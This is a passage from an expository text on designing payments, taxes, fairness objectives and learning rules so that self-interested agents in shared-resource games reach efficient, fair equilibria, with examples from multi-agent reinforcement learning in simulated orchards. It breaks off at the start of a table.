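
(expected value of P × ℓ(P)) / (x × ℓ(x)).

If cost equals the number of users, this ratio is (x² + x)/x² = 1 + 1/x, which is highest at x = 1 and gives a factor of 2. If cost is a higher power of the number of users, the same calculation gives the 5, 15 and 52 in the last column of the table.

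Real networks are usually easier. If the delay on a road is ax + b and a is at most 1% of a + b, a lone driver's contribution to congestion is at most 1% of their travel time. The factor is then at most 1.01, so taxes can bring every equilibrium within about 1% of the optimum. The large numbers in the table arise only for resources where one more user makes a big difference.

### Paying contributors from a fixed budget

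Some platforms need to attract agents to a shared resource instead of keeping them away. A video or music service, for example, depends on people who decide whether to contribute. *Compensation Design* models a platform with a fixed budget B that pays those who take part. Each agent has a private cost of taking part and joins if its payment exceeds that cost. The platform knows only the value v(S) that any group S of contributors would produce together. An extra contributor never lowers this value, but adds less when there are already more contributors.

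Dividing the budget in proportion to the contributors' Shapley values may leave no pure equilibrium. In an example with four agents, scaled to a budget of 60, the agents' costs are 15, 10, 12 and 20. Agent 3 always wants to take part, and the other three keep joining and leaving.

| Taking part alongside agent 3 | Next move | Payment if in | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Agent 2 joins | 10.4 | 10 |
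| Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1 leaves | 14.6 | 15 |
| Agent 2 | Agent 4 joins | 20.5 | 20 |
| Agents 2 and 4 | Agent 2 leaves | 9.5 | 10 |
| Agent 4 | Agent 1 joins | 15.4 | 15 |
| Agents 1 and 4 | Agent 4 leaves | 19.6 | 20 |

After the last move, agent 1 is again alone with agent 3, and the cycle repeats. In the remaining combinations, at least one agent also wants to change its choice. The cycle arises because the budget is fixed. Agent 1's Shapley value is the same whether or not agent 4 joins agents 1 and 3, but its payment falls from 17.6 to 15.4 because the budget of 60 is divided over a larger total value. Such cycles can occur even when every agent's cost is a tiny fraction of the budget.

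The platform can avoid the cycle by paying each contributor

B × [v(S) − v(S without i)]/v(S),

its marginal contribution as a fraction of the total value. These payments never exceed the budget, because with diminishing returns the marginal contributions add up to no more than v(S). If agent i has cost cᵢ, it gains by joining exactly when

(1 − cᵢ/B) × v(S with i) > v(S).

The agents' improving moves all raise the same function, which is the total value multiplied by a factor of 1 − cᵢ/B for each agent taking part. As in a potential game, the moves must eventually stop, provided every cost is below the budget. The four-agent example has two equilibria, in which agent 3 takes part with either agent 1 or agent 2. The platform gets 87% or 77% of the best value it could have bought by paying the agents exactly their costs.

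The general guarantee is lower. Let k be the highest cost as a fraction of the budget. At an equilibrium, an agent that stays out would add at most (cᵢ/B)/(1 − k) of the current value. The agents in the best affordable group have total costs of at most B, so together they could add at most 1/(1 − k) of the current value. The equilibrium therefore achieves at least

(1 − k)/(2 − k)

of the best affordable value. This is 40% in the example, where k is one third, and it approaches one half when every cost is small. *Compensation Design* proves that no deterministic payment rule can guarantee more than half without using the agents' costs. If some costs are as large as the budget, every deterministic rule can fail completely, but a rule that randomises between two payment schemes still guarantees a third.

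Agents may take an extremely long time to reach an equilibrium, as in general congestion games, but agents that learn from experience still achieve the same guarantee on average. The guarantee covers only the value to the platform, not what the contributors spend or earn, so a rule that does well by this measure can leave many of them barely covering their costs.

### Steering agents through their beliefs

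A coordinator can also change what each agent believes about the others without changing the payoffs. In *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025), a coordinator chooses a target outcome and gives each agent a *conjecture*, a formula for predicting how the others will respond to the agent's choice. The agent then maximises its own payoff as if the formula were correct.

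For two agents in the harvesting game, the best equal outcome is for each to take ¼. Suppose the coordinator tells each agent that the other will match whatever it takes. An agent that takes x then expects to earn x(1 − 2x), which is highest at x = ¼. Both agents take ¼, and each sees its conjecture about the other confirmed. With n agents, the same conjecture leads each to take 1/(2n), which maximizes welfare.

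Morri and colleagues prove that suitable conjectures exist under fairly mild conditions on the payoffs. Straight-line formulas suffice. The agents then reach the target if each one's expected payoff has its maximum as its only stationary point, as with x(1 − 2x). The method also saves computation, because each agent solves a separate problem without having to observe or model the others.

The conjecture is accurate only at the target. If one agent took ⅜ and the other stayed at ¼, the first would expect 0.094 but earn 0.141. If the other did respond in its own interest, it would take less, not more. An agent that experiments will discover the error, and an owner who knows the game will not believe the conjecture. Morri and colleagues consider stricter conditions that bring the conjectures closer to the agents' real responses, but these give the coordinator less freedom to choose the target.

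Their model starts from a version that doesn't depend on false beliefs, in which the coordinator settles any difference between the payoff the conjecture predicts and the one the agent receives. The agent that took ⅜ would have to hand over its unexpected gain of 0.047, so it would have no reason to leave ¼. At the target the difference is zero and no one pays, but the coordinator must be able to observe every agent's take and collect from any agent that departs from the target.

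## Designing for fairness as well as efficiency

The charges and rebates in the harvesting game left every agent with the same payoff, but only because the agents were identical. Efficiency alone does not determine how much each agent gets. When agents maximise their marginal contributions, any way of dividing half the resource among them is an equilibrium, even one that leaves an agent with nothing. A designer who cares about the division has to choose a standard of fairness and then find utility functions or payments whose equilibrium meets it.

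### Measuring equality

The simplest standard is equal payoffs. Engineers often measure how close an outcome comes to it with an index named after the computer scientist Raj Jain. If agent i receives uᵢ, the index is

(u₁ + … + uₙ)² / [n × (u₁² + … + uₙ²)].

The fairness index equals 1 when everyone receives the same amount and 1/n when one of n agents receives everything. *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, which proposed the index, gives the example of dividing 20 dollars among 100 people. If ten people get 2 dollars each and the rest get nothing, the index is 0.10, the same as the fraction of people who got anything. Limiting the ratio between payoffs guarantees a minimum index, which is 0.75 if nobody can receive more than three times as much as anyone else.

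Another common measure, the Gini index, is the average gap between two agents' payoffs divided by twice the average payoff. It is 0 when all payoffs are equal and close to 1 when one agent in a large group has everything.

The fairness index depends on what the designer measures. Suppose several users send data along the same network path, and some may have more packets in transit than others. They all have the same delay, so the index is 1 for delay, but it can be much lower for data delivered.

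An equal outcome can also be wasteful. Ten selfish harvesters earn 0.0083 each, which gives a perfect score on both measures, but their combined payoff is only 33% of the best welfare. A useful objective therefore has to reward high payoffs as well as equal ones.

### Maximising the product of payoffs

*Proportional fairness* does this by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, or equivalently their product. Doubling any agent's payoff adds the same amount to the sum, so an extra unit counts for more when it goes to an agent that has little. If u* is the proportionally fair outcome and the possible payoffs form a convex set, every other possible outcome u satisfies

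(u₁ − u₁*)/u₁* + … + (uₙ − uₙ*)/uₙ* ≤ 0.

In other words, no change brings percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses.

In the harvesting game, an agent that takes xᵢ earns xᵢ(1 − T), where T is the total take. If every agent maximises the sum of everyone's logarithms, an extra unit is worth

1/xᵢ − n/(1 − T)

to the agent that takes it. Setting this to zero gives xᵢ = (1 − T)/n for every agent, so all the takes are equal and T = ½. Ten agents take 0.05 each and earn 0.025 each. This is the most they can earn together, and it is the only equilibrium in which all payoffs are positive.

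An agent needs little information under this design. It does best by taking 1/(n + 1) of what the others leave of the resource, where n is the number of agents, whereas a selfish agent takes half. Because each agent responds less to changes in what the others take, the system is also more stable. Ten selfish agents that all adjust at once end up alternating between taking too much and taking nothing, but ten agents that follow this rule settle at 0.05 each.

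Multiplying the agents' payoffs can fail when payoffs are zero or negative. If two agents take nothing, the product stays at zero whatever either does alone, so neither has a reason to start. Losses are worse, because two negative payoffs multiply to a positive number. If two agents each take the whole resource, each loses 1 and the product is 1, far above the 0.016 at the fair outcome. A program that multiplied payoffs without checking their signs could settle on this outcome.

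### What fairness costs when agents differ

Suppose agent 1 is twice as productive as agent 2, so it earns 2x₁(1 − T). Total welfare is highest when agent 1 takes half of the resource and agent 2 takes nothing. The product of the payoffs doubles for every allocation, so it is still highest when each agent takes ¼ of the resource. The agents then earn 0.25 and 0.125, a total of 0.375 instead of 0.5, so proportional fairness reduces total welfare by 25%.

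A designer can choose other compromises from a family of objectives, the sum over all agents of

uᵢ^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or log uᵢ when γ = 1.

Engineers call this family α-fairness, but calling the exponent γ avoids confusion with α, the unrelated weight on the common welfare. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) interprets the exponent as an exchange rate. If agent j has more than agent i, a gain of one unit for agent i makes up for a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^γ units for agent j. If agent j has twice as much, that loss is two units at γ = 1 and four at γ = 2.

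| γ | Takes of agents 1 and 2 | Payoffs | Total | Jain's index of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total welfare) | 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33, 0.17 | 0.33, 0.08 | 0.417 | 0.74 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.21, 0.29 | 0.21, 0.15 | 0.354 | 0.97 |
| Very large (worst-off agent) | 0.17, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.333 | 1 |

Above γ = 1, the less productive agent gets the larger share of the resource. The last row maximises the lowest payoff. Compared with proportional fairness, agent 2 gains only 0.04 and agent 1 loses 0.08.

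The fraction of welfare lost in this way is called the *price of fairness*. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) calculates the largest possible losses for convex sets of payoffs. When two agents have the same maximum payoff, proportional fairness reduces total welfare by at most 6.7%. The bound rises to 47% for ten agents and 81% for a hundred.

In the worst case for ten agents, three can each earn 1 from a third of a resource, while the other seven each need the whole resource to earn 1. The highest possible total is 3, but proportional fairness gives every agent a tenth of the resource. The three then earn 0.3 each and the seven earn 0.1 each, for a total of 1.6.

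The losses can be even larger when the agents' best possible payoffs differ. If one of ten harvesters is far more productive than the rest, equal shares give it only a tenth of the resource, and the group loses almost 90% of its possible total payoff. Cao and colleagues prove that the price of fairness is highest in cases like this, where one agent's best possible payoff is far larger than all the others'.

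Total welfare is meaningful only if the payoffs have a common unit, such as money, minutes of delay or years of life. If agent 1 is no more productive than agent 2 but its program records payoffs in units half the size, the 25% loss is an accounting error. Proportional fairness avoids this error because multiplying one agent's payoffs by a constant doesn't change which outcome is proportionally fair.

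### Altruism on a logarithmic scale

Agents need not give everyone's payoff equal weight. In the design of Xu and colleagues, each agent maximises

log uᵢ + α × (the sum of log uⱼ over all the other agents).

At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it maximises the product of all payoffs.

For dilemmas between two agents, they calculated the smallest α at which mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. If only one defects, it gets the temptation payoff T (not the total take, in this formula) and the other gets S. An agent has no reason to abandon mutual cooperation if (1 + α) log R is at least log T + α log S, so the threshold is

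(log T − log R)/(log R − log S).

The two radio transmitters have T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, which gives log 1.25/log 4, or about 0.16. A small weight on the other transmitter's payoff is therefore enough to make mutual restraint stable.

However, mutual jamming is also stable. A transmitter that retreats alone halves its own payoff from 2 to 1 and multiplies the other's by 2.5, so it retreats only if α is above log 2/log 2.5, or about 0.76. When α is between 0.16 and 0.76, transmitters that start by jamming each other continue. If they used plain payoffs instead of their logarithms, with the same weights, restraint would become stable and jamming unstable at the same point, α = ⅓. The logarithms make cooperation easier to maintain but harder to start, because they magnify the loss of the agent that goes first.

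The threshold also depends on the zero point of the payoff scale. Adding 10 units to every payoff raises the threshold from 0.16 to 0.29, although selfish transmitters would behave exactly as before. The selfishness level has the opposite weakness, since it stays the same when a constant is added but changes when one agent's payoffs are rescaled. A designer who uses logarithms has to decide what counts as zero, for example by measuring each payoff from what the agent would have without an agreement.

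### Learning to be fair

Xu and colleagues also trained seven agents in CleanUp, a simulated orchard beside a river. Agents earn a reward only for picking apples, but apples stop growing when the river gets too dirty, and an agent cannot clean and pick at the same time. Each agent had its own neural network and saw only the area around itself.

With α = 1, agents that maximised the sum of logarithms collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training and shared them fairly evenly. Agents that maximised the plain sum levelled off near 40 apples, with a Gini index of about 0.8. Only two of these seven agents learned to pick apples, and the others cleaned the river or did nothing.

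The second group probably collected less because its agents had trouble learning, as agents with the team utility often do. The logarithmic objective divides the learning signal from each agent's rewards by that agent's expected return, so the signal from successful pickers no longer dominates. The result does not show that fairness raises the highest attainable total, because a group that succeeded in maximising the total would have collected at least as much as any other.

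Results for other values of α support this explanation. Agents with α = 0.7 collected the most apples, and those with α = 1 collected the fewest and shared them least evenly. At α = 0.2, the harvest was lower than at 0.7 because the agents put less effort into coordinating the cleaning. A little self-interest seems to have helped each agent learn what its own actions achieved. The apples grew back quickly enough that seven agents put little pressure on the supply, so the experiment provides less evidence about fairness under scarcity.

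The method had no proof that learning would converge. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a related procedure, in which all agents share one objective from the γ family and update their behavior one at a time, in random order and by a limited amount each time. Under this procedure the objective never falls, and the agents approach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. The proof assumes that rewards are positive and that every agent observes the whole state, and the programs used in the experiments only approximate the procedure.

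In CleanUp and in an orchard that overpicking can ruin, higher exponents generally led to more equal harvests. Training became unstable above γ = 1 because the objective then depends mainly on the worst-off agents, so one agent that fails to learn can disrupt the signal for all the others. Agents trained with the earlier method, which lacks a proof, collected at least as many apples in most comparisons.

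### Charging users step by step

Competing owners have little reason to give their agents any of these utilities. An operator that can charge for a resource can instead design a fair way for users to split its cost.

The harvesting game is already a cost-sharing game. Since xᵢ(1 − T) = xᵢ − xᵢT, each agent gets a benefit of xᵢ and bears a cost of xᵢT. The costs add up to T², and each agent bears a part in proportion to its use. Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, proposed a different division. Rank the agents from the smallest user to the largest, and let C be the cost of a given total. The smallest user pays

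C(nx₁)/n,

its equal share of what the cost would be if everyone took as much as it does. The second smallest pays the same amount plus

[C(x₁ + (n − 1)x₂) − C(nx₁)]/(n − 1),

its share of the extra cost if everyone else moved up to its level. The calculation continues in this way up to the largest user, and the payments always add up to the actual cost.

Two harvesters earn 0.125 each if they take ¼ each, but in the original game either could gain by raising its take to ⅜. With serial shares, the harvester that raises its take bears all of the extra cost, so it transfers 0.031 to the other. It then earns 0.109, and the other still earns 0.125.

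Under serial shares, any number n of identical harvesters has only one equilibrium, in which each takes 1/(2n) and the total is ½. This achieves the full welfare with equal payoffs and a balanced budget, whereas Shapley shares left ten agents with 33% of it.

The equilibrium is unique because small users don't have to react to large ones. The smallest user's best choice doesn't depend on how much more the others take. Once that choice is fixed, the next smallest user can make its own, and so on. Moulin and Shenker prove that when users have convex preferences and costs rise ever faster with use, this argument holds and no group of users can gain by deviating together. No other smooth way of sharing the cost gives a unique equilibrium for all such preferences.

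### Fair queues

Shenker's *Making Greed Work in Networks* applies the same rule to a network switch. User i sends packets at an average rate rᵢ, and the switch can handle one packet per unit of time. If the rates add up to T, an average of T/(1 − T) packets are in the queue. The switch cannot change this total, but it can control whose packets wait.

Most switches at the time served packets in order of arrival, so each user's share of the queue was proportional to its sending rate. Suppose two users send at rates of 0.2 and 0.6. The queue averages 4 packets, and 1 of them belongs to the light user. If the heavy user raises its rate to 0.7, the light user has an average of 2 packets in the queue, although its own rate hasn't changed.

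Serial sharing, which Shenker calls Fair Share, gives the light user a queue of 0.33 packets in both cases. The switch can achieve this with priorities. It puts all of the light user's packets in the top class, along with an equal flow from the heavy user, and sends the rest of the heavy user's packets only when the top class is empty.

Among rules that meet a technical condition and under which sending more lengthens a user's own queue and shortens nobody else's, Fair Share is the only one that always leads to a single equilibrium. It is also the only one that always protects users from each other, meaning that no user's queue is longer than it would be if everyone sent at that user's rate. Under Fair Share, a user who has chosen its best rate would not prefer another user's combination of rate and queue. Serving users in order of arrival guarantees none of these three properties.

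Fair Share also removes the reward for manipulating other agents. In the original harvesting game, one of two owners could gain by telling its agent that a unit is worth 1.25 instead of 1. With serial shares, the other agent stays at ¼, the greedy agent takes ⅜, and its owner's earnings fall from 0.125 to 0.109. Shenker proves more generally that a user that anticipates everyone else's reactions does no better than one that adjusts its rate by trial and error.

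### Why some waste remains

Serial shares are fully efficient when users are identical but not when they differ. Suppose each unit is worth 1 to agent 1 and 1.2 to agent 2, and the total cost is still T².

| | Costs in proportion to use | Serial shares | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes | 0.27, 0.47 | 0.25, 0.35 | 0, 0.60 |
| Net payoffs | 0.07, 0.22 | 0.125, 0.185 | 0, 0.36 |
| Total | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

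With serial shares, total use is 0.6, so an extra unit costs the pair 1.2. Agent 1 pays only 1 for it, because its charge is calculated as if agent 2 took no more than agent 1 does. If agent 1 took 0.01 less, it would lose a benefit of 0.01 and the total cost would fall by almost 0.012, so the two could split the saving and both be better off. But agent 1 would count the full cost only if its charge depended on how much agent 2 takes, which serial sharing rules out to protect small users.

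Costs proportional to use are less efficient and less fair. They produce a lower total, and agent 1 would prefer agent 2's take and cost to its own.

Shenker proves that for a switch, no rule of the kind described above makes every equilibrium efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for some users and worse for none. An equilibrium can be efficient only if all users send at the same rate, and Fair Share reaches every efficient equilibrium that any of these rules can reach. The impossibility comes from the way users interact in a queue. If the total cost were the sum of the squares of the individual rates, no user would impose a cost on another, and a rule that assigned each user the square of its own rate would make every equilibrium efficient.

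### Guaranteed shares

An agent that has to decide whether to join a common resource may not know who else will use it or how heavily. It can still ask for a limit on how badly the others' choices could affect it. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2026), in *Tight Guarantees in the Commons*, study such limits, leaving incentives and efficiency aside. If the agents' choices x₁, …, xₙ produce a joint cost W, they look for functions g⁻ and g⁺ such that

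g⁻(x₁) + … + g⁻(xₙ) ≤ W(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ g⁺(x₁) + … + g⁺(xₙ)

for all possible choices. A rule can then promise each agent a cost between g⁻(xᵢ) and g⁺(xᵢ), whatever the others do. The guarantees are tight if no one can narrow this range without breaking a promise in some case.

When each agent's use makes the others' use more costly, as in the harvesting game, the only tight upper limit on an agent's cost is W(xᵢ, …, xᵢ)/n, its equal share of the total if everyone made the same choice. For ten harvesters, this limit is 10xᵢ². An agent that takes 0.05 then bears a cost of at most 0.025 and keeps at least 0.025, the same amount it would earn at the equal optimum. If costs were divided in proportion to use and the other nine each took the whole resource, the same agent would bear a cost of 0.45.

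Designers can choose different lower limits on what an agent pays, and the choice determines how the rule treats agents that abstain. Under serial sharing, an agent pays at least what its use would cost if it were alone, so an agent that takes nothing pays nothing. A reversed version starts with the largest user instead of the smallest. If one of two harvesters takes the whole resource and the other takes nothing, the cost is 1. The user pays 2, as if both had taken everything, and the abstainer receives the extra 1. Every tight lower limit except serial sharing's can reward restraint in this way.

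The designer faces a similar choice when users share a machine. Suppose three users need capacities of 2, 4 and 10, each unit costs 1, and the machine has to meet only the largest need. Serial sharing charges them 0.67, 1.67 and 7.67. If the designer treats a capacity of 4 as normal and splits its cost equally among all three, the charges are 1.33, 1.33 and 7.33. Both divisions come from tight guarantees, so the choice between them depends on whether a user with small needs should help pay for the normal capacity.

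### Taxing payoffs and dividing the proceeds

The 25% loss in the example with unequal harvesters arose because each agent could keep only what it harvested. If agents can pay each other, the more productive one can do all the harvesting and share the proceeds.

Gao and Huang (2017), in *Achieving an Efficient and Fair Equilibrium Through Taxation*, propose an income tax that does this. An operator taxes the part of each agent's payoff above an exemption δᵢ and divides the revenue from each agent equally among the others. If it pays out β times what it collects, the tax rate has to be

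(n − 1)/(n − 1 + β).

With a balanced budget, β is 1 and the rate is (n − 1)/n. Each agent then ends up with

W/n + δᵢ − the average exemption.

Every agent gets an equal share of the total welfare plus or minus a fixed amount, so each does best by raising the total. The tax rate ensures efficiency, and the exemptions determine how the welfare is divided. Gao and Huang prove that this is the only rate that works in every game.

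For two transmitters, the tax rate is 50%. With equal exemptions, each gets 4 units if both show restraint, 3 if one spreads out and 2 if both do, so restraint is the only equilibrium. In the example with unequal harvesters, agent 1 takes half of the resource and each agent ends up with 0.25. Proportional fairness without payments gave them 0.25 and 0.125, so the tax doubles agent 2's payoff without reducing agent 1's. Both also do better than at the selfish equilibrium, where they get 0.22 and 0.11.

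The rate is high in larger groups. For ten agents, it is 90% with a balanced budget, 95% if the operator keeps half of the revenue, and 82% if the operator doubles the revenue from its own funds. If the operator could not see one of an agent's costs, such as effort or electricity, the agent would bear all of that cost and receive only a tenth of the benefit. The operator must therefore observe net payoffs. For a particular unequal division, it must also know the highest attainable welfare before it sets the exemptions.

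The scheme assumes that all agents know the rules and everyone's payoffs. Even then, it guarantees only that some equilibrium is efficient. Agents that learn by trial and error also get a signal as noisy as the team utility.

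## Reward design for agents that learn

An equilibrium is useful only if the agents reach it. When a game has several equilibria, how the agents adjust their choices determines which one they reach and how long that takes.

### Taking turns, with and without mistakes

In *best-response dynamics*, the agents take turns. On its turn, an agent calculates what each of its actions would earn if the others kept theirs, and switches to the best one. In a finite potential game, this process ends at a pure equilibrium, but the equilibrium may be a poor one.

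Borowski and Marden (2015) give a two-agent example in *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games*. Agent 1 can use resource X or Y, and agent 2 can use Y or Z. X yields 2, Z yields 1, and Y yields a total of 3 whether one or both agents use it. Each agent's utility is its marginal contribution to welfare. Welfare is 5 if the agents use X and Y, 4 if they use Y and Z, and 3 in the other two cases. If either agent switches from one of the first two combinations, welfare falls to 3, so both combinations are equilibria. Best-response agents that start on Y and Z therefore stay there, with welfare of 4 instead of the possible 5.

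*Log-linear learning*, which the economist Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993, lets agents make occasional mistakes. In each round, chance picks one agent. It calculates its utility for every action, as before, but then chooses at random, taking action b with probability

e^(βUᵢ(b)) / (the sum of e^(βUᵢ(c)) over all its actions c),

where Uᵢ(b) is what it would earn from b if the others stayed put. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the agent nearly always picks the best action, and costly mistakes become rarer than cheap ones.

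An agent that chooses between a welfare of 5 and a welfare of 3 picks the better option e^(2β) times as often as the worse one. Moves back and forth between these two combinations therefore balance when the agents spend e^(2β) times as long at the better one. The same reasoning applies to every pair of combinations that differ in one agent's action. In the long run, the share of time the agents spend at a combination a is proportional to

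e^(βφ(a)),

where φ is the potential. With marginal contributions, the potential is welfare itself, so the agents spend the most time at the optimum. The table gives the results for the two-agent example.

| β | Time at the optimum | Time at the worse equilibrium | Average rounds to get from the worse equilibrium to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 8 |
| 1 | 61% | 22% | 9 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 43 |
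| 5 | 99% | 1% | 300 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 44,000 |

Agents that rarely make mistakes seldom leave the optimum, but they seldom leave the worse equilibrium either.

Log-linear learning favours the outcome with the highest potential, even if welfare is low there. With the two transmitters' original payoffs, the potential is highest when both spread out, so the rule would lead them to the worst outcome. The designer has to align the potential with welfare before using the rule.

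### How long the best equilibrium takes

In *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024) prove the first bound on the time log-linear learning needs in any potential game. In their bound, β must grow in proportion to the number of agents so that the many poor combinations of actions don't outweigh the few good ones. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million combinations. The number of rounds grows exponentially with β. They argue that exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions, because even approximating the maximum of a general potential is NP-complete.

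Convergence can be faster when many agents are alike. Borowski and Marden divide the agents into groups whose members have the same actions and care only about how many agents in each group choose each action. They also let agents with unusual choices revise them more often. For a fixed number of groups, the convergence time then grows only slightly faster than the number of agents, even if agents occasionally join or leave. However, their bound grows exponentially with the number of groups and actions, so it is of little use for a system in which every agent is different.

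According to *From Game-theoretic Multi-agent Log-Linear Learning to Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard analysis of log-linear learning assumes a potential game in which agents revise one at a time and can always choose any action. A robot that can move only to neighbouring positions breaks the last assumption, and the unmodified rule may then favour a worse outcome. In *Revisiting log-linear learning*, Marden and Shamma (2012) developed variants that still favour the potential's maximum when agents move simultaneously, have changing options or know less about their utilities. One simple variant has the agent compare its current action with a single random alternative. Maddux and colleagues show that this takes about as long as the full rule, although the agent needs only two utility values per round.

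### Equilibria that are hard to find

Agents may take a long time to reach an equilibrium, even if the designer would accept any equilibrium. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved this for congestion games with a construction in which each agent joins one of two teams and certain trios of agents have a weight. If all three members of a trio join the same team, each receives a penalty equal to that weight. Otherwise the trio adds no penalty.

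This is a congestion game because each trio can be represented by two resources, one per team, that carry no penalty for up to two users. The potential, which the agents reduce with every move, is the total weight of the undivided trios. An equilibrium is a division into teams that no single switch improves, and computer scientists already knew that finding one is among the hardest local search problems. Each switch may reduce the total only slightly, so the agents may need a huge number of switches. Fabrikant and colleagues show that in some games, even the shortest sequence of improving moves from a bad starting point to any equilibrium is exponentially long, whatever order the agents move in.

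The difficulty remains for other kinds of equilibrium. Paccagnan notes that finding the equilibrium with the highest welfare is NP-complete, and *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (2020) shows that equilibria are hard to compute even if agents can randomise their choices.

Equilibria are easy to find in games with certain structures. If all drivers travel between the same two points, a planner can replace each road with one lane per driver. The first lane has the delay of a single driver on that road, the second has the delay when two share it, and so on. A standard minimum-cost flow algorithm then minimises the potential, which gives an equilibrium. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) describes a condition under which best responses settle quickly. It holds, for example, when each agent picks any five resources from its own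 list. The data caches that stored five items each met this condition and settled within 11 rounds.

The designer can also accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could cut its cost by more than a given factor. Finding one is in general as hard as finding an exact equilibrium, but *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis and Fanelli, 2011) gives a fast method for delays that rise linearly. The method moves the agents through a short sequence of best responses until none could reduce its cost to much less than half.

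The hard cases also depend on exact costs. In *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games*, Giannakopoulos (2023) adds a small random error to every cost and lets agents move only when doing so cuts their cost by more than a fixed percentage. The expected number of moves is then polynomial in the numbers of agents and resources, for any starting point and any order of turns. If delays vary a little by chance and agents ignore tiny savings, they are therefore less likely to need as many moves as the worst-case theorems suggest.

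### Learning to empty an orchard

The agents so far can calculate what each action would earn. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent starts without this knowledge and uses the rewards it receives to adjust its *policy*, the rule that turns what it observes into actions. In a resource game that unfolds over time, its actions also change the situation that everyone faces next, so the value of an action depends on what the other agents, who are also learning, will do later. *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2022) explains that results for repeated games therefore do not carry over directly. It extends log-linear learning to teams whose members all receive the same reward, but users of a commons have different rewards.

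In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained twelve selfish agents in a simulated orchard, an early version of the environment now called Harvest or Commons Harvest. Each agent had its own neural network, saw only part of the map and received a reward of 1 for each apple it picked. At each step, an empty spot had a 5% chance of regrowing an apple if three apples were close by, and a 1% chance if only two were. If there were none, nothing grew there until the game restarted at the end of its 1,000 steps.

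A single agent learned to harvest without destroying its supply, but the group of twelve did not. For roughly the first 900 games, the agents moved clumsily and apples stayed plentiful. They then became so good at finding apples that they emptied the orchard about halfway through each game. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had been acting at random.

After about 1,500 games, the harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level. The agents had a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, and they learned to use it against competitors. With fewer agents picking at any time, the apples could grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents depleted the orchard much more often.

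This recovery made the agents less equal. In a version where only one agent had the beam, it drove the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more than they did. When all the agents had the beam, and walls made parts of the orchard easy to defend, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. On a map with one especially productive area, the others never caught up.

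### Penalties for being ahead or behind

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the reward instead of relying on conflict. They used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had developed to explain human behavior:

uᵢ = rᵢ − κ × (average amount by which others are ahead) − η × (average amount by which agent i is ahead).

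Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, and the amount by which an agent is ahead or behind is set to zero when it would be negative. Because agents pick apples at different moments, the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

Groups of five agents played two games, Harvest and Cleanup. In Cleanup, cleaning the river earns no reward but keeps the apples growing. Each game of Cleanup starts with waste covering 40% of the river, the level at which apples stop growing. Selfish learners failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

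In Cleanup, penalising agents for being ahead typically led two of the five to clean regularly, and the group's return rose substantially. Nearly all the agents needed this penalty, however, because selfish agents could exploit those that had it. Penalising agents for being behind brought no comparable benefit, since it gave them no direct reason to clean.

The results were reversed in Harvest. A penalty for being ahead helped only a little, but a single agent with a penalty for being behind could make the whole group harvest more sustainably. It did so by fining others, and each fine subtracted 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's, the equivalent of fifty apples. The agents consumed more apples, but the fines cancelled much of the resulting gain in reward.

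The researchers got their strongest results with κ = 5 and η = 0.05. These weights would hardly help in the one-shot harvesting game, where an agent that takes xᵢ earns xᵢ(1 − T) and T is the total take. Ten selfish agents take 0.909 in total. With η = 0.05 alone, they could settle at any equal division totaling between 0.905 and 0.909. The total could be anywhere from 0.909 to 0.984 with κ = 5 alone, because an agent that cuts back falls behind the others. At the upper end, welfare is 6% of the best possible, compared with 33% for selfish agents.

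The improvement in the simulated orchard therefore depended on what agents could do and learn there. Hughes and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to timing. The harm from overpicking comes late and affects everyone, while the penalty or fine comes soon after the offence. When the researchers delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

### Measuring how much reward to share

In reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and the others split the rest equally, with no comparison between agents. A game's *self-interest level* is the largest s at which every agent still does best to cooperate. Willis and colleagues had noted that repeating a one-shot dilemma a fixed number of times leaves this level unchanged. But the orchard in Commons Harvest changes from one step to the next, so they had to use learning agents to estimate the level for the seven-agent game.

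The researchers deliberately made the starting conditions difficult by training the agents without sharing rewards, first alone and then with one more agent at a time until there were seven. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four kept the orchard healthy, but groups of five to seven destroyed it. The researchers lowered s in steps only after this training. If agents abandon a selfish equilibrium they have already learned, their cooperation is probably not just the result of a lucky starting point.

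They did the same in Clean Up, their version of the river game. The table gives the total reward at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Share each agent keeps (s) | Total reward | Standard deviation |
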